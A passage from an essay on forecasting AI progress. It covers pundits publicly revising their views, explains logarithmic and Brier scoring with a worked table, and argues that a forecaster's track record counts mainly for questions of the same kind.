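Patel's change of mind is more informative because he had argued the opposite in public. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he points out that for a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that the models' poor ability to learn limited their usefulness. However, a podcaster also gains listeners from a dramatic change of mind. De Neufville revised his view too. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and a year later he wrote that they were close, citing the important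 open problems in mathematics they had since solved. He also told readers that he had been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, so they could discount his view if they wished.

### Keeping score

Anyone who writes down probabilities can grade them. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster loses log₂(1/*p*) points, where *p* is the probability they gave to what happened, and whoever loses the fewest points in total wins. A forecaster who gave 100% loses nothing, one who gave 50% loses 1 point, one who gave 25% loses 2, and one who gave 1% loses 6.6.

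Here are four people judging four announcements, of which the first and last turn out to be true.

| Forecaster | First (true) | Second (false) | Third (false) | Fourth (true) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 6.9 |
| Doubts everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 6.9 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4.0 |
| Checks each one | 80% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 1.9 |

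The believer and the doubter did equally badly, and both would have done better by admitting that they had no idea. The one who checked did much better than either, without being very sure of anything.

Exaggerating increases the expected loss under this score. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely expects to lose 0.88 points by saying 70% and 1.10 by saying 90%. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong loses infinitely many points, which is a good reason never to say 0%. Mayland mentions another common measure, the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome and is gentler on extreme errors. If an event happens, the Brier penalties for having given it 2% and 0.1% are almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.998, while the logarithmic penalties are 5.6 and 10.

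The difference between two people's logarithmic scores also gives a likelihood ratio. On the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters lost 15.0 points and the experts 9.0. The 6-point gap means the experts' forecasts gave 2⁶, or 64, times as much probability to what happened. Treating the four questions as a single surprise, with an average gap of 1.5 points, reduces the factor to nearly 3. That is a fair reason to trust those experts somewhat more than the superforecasters about AI's abilities, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as energy and weapons.

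A forecaster's good record therefore counts mainly for questions of the same kind. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people earned their reputations by predicting AI's technical progress, where extending trend lines worked well, but that they were worse at forecasting politics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI turns out. When a forecaster who was right about benchmarks predicts what AI will do to employment, readers should find and score that person's earlier forecasts about employment.
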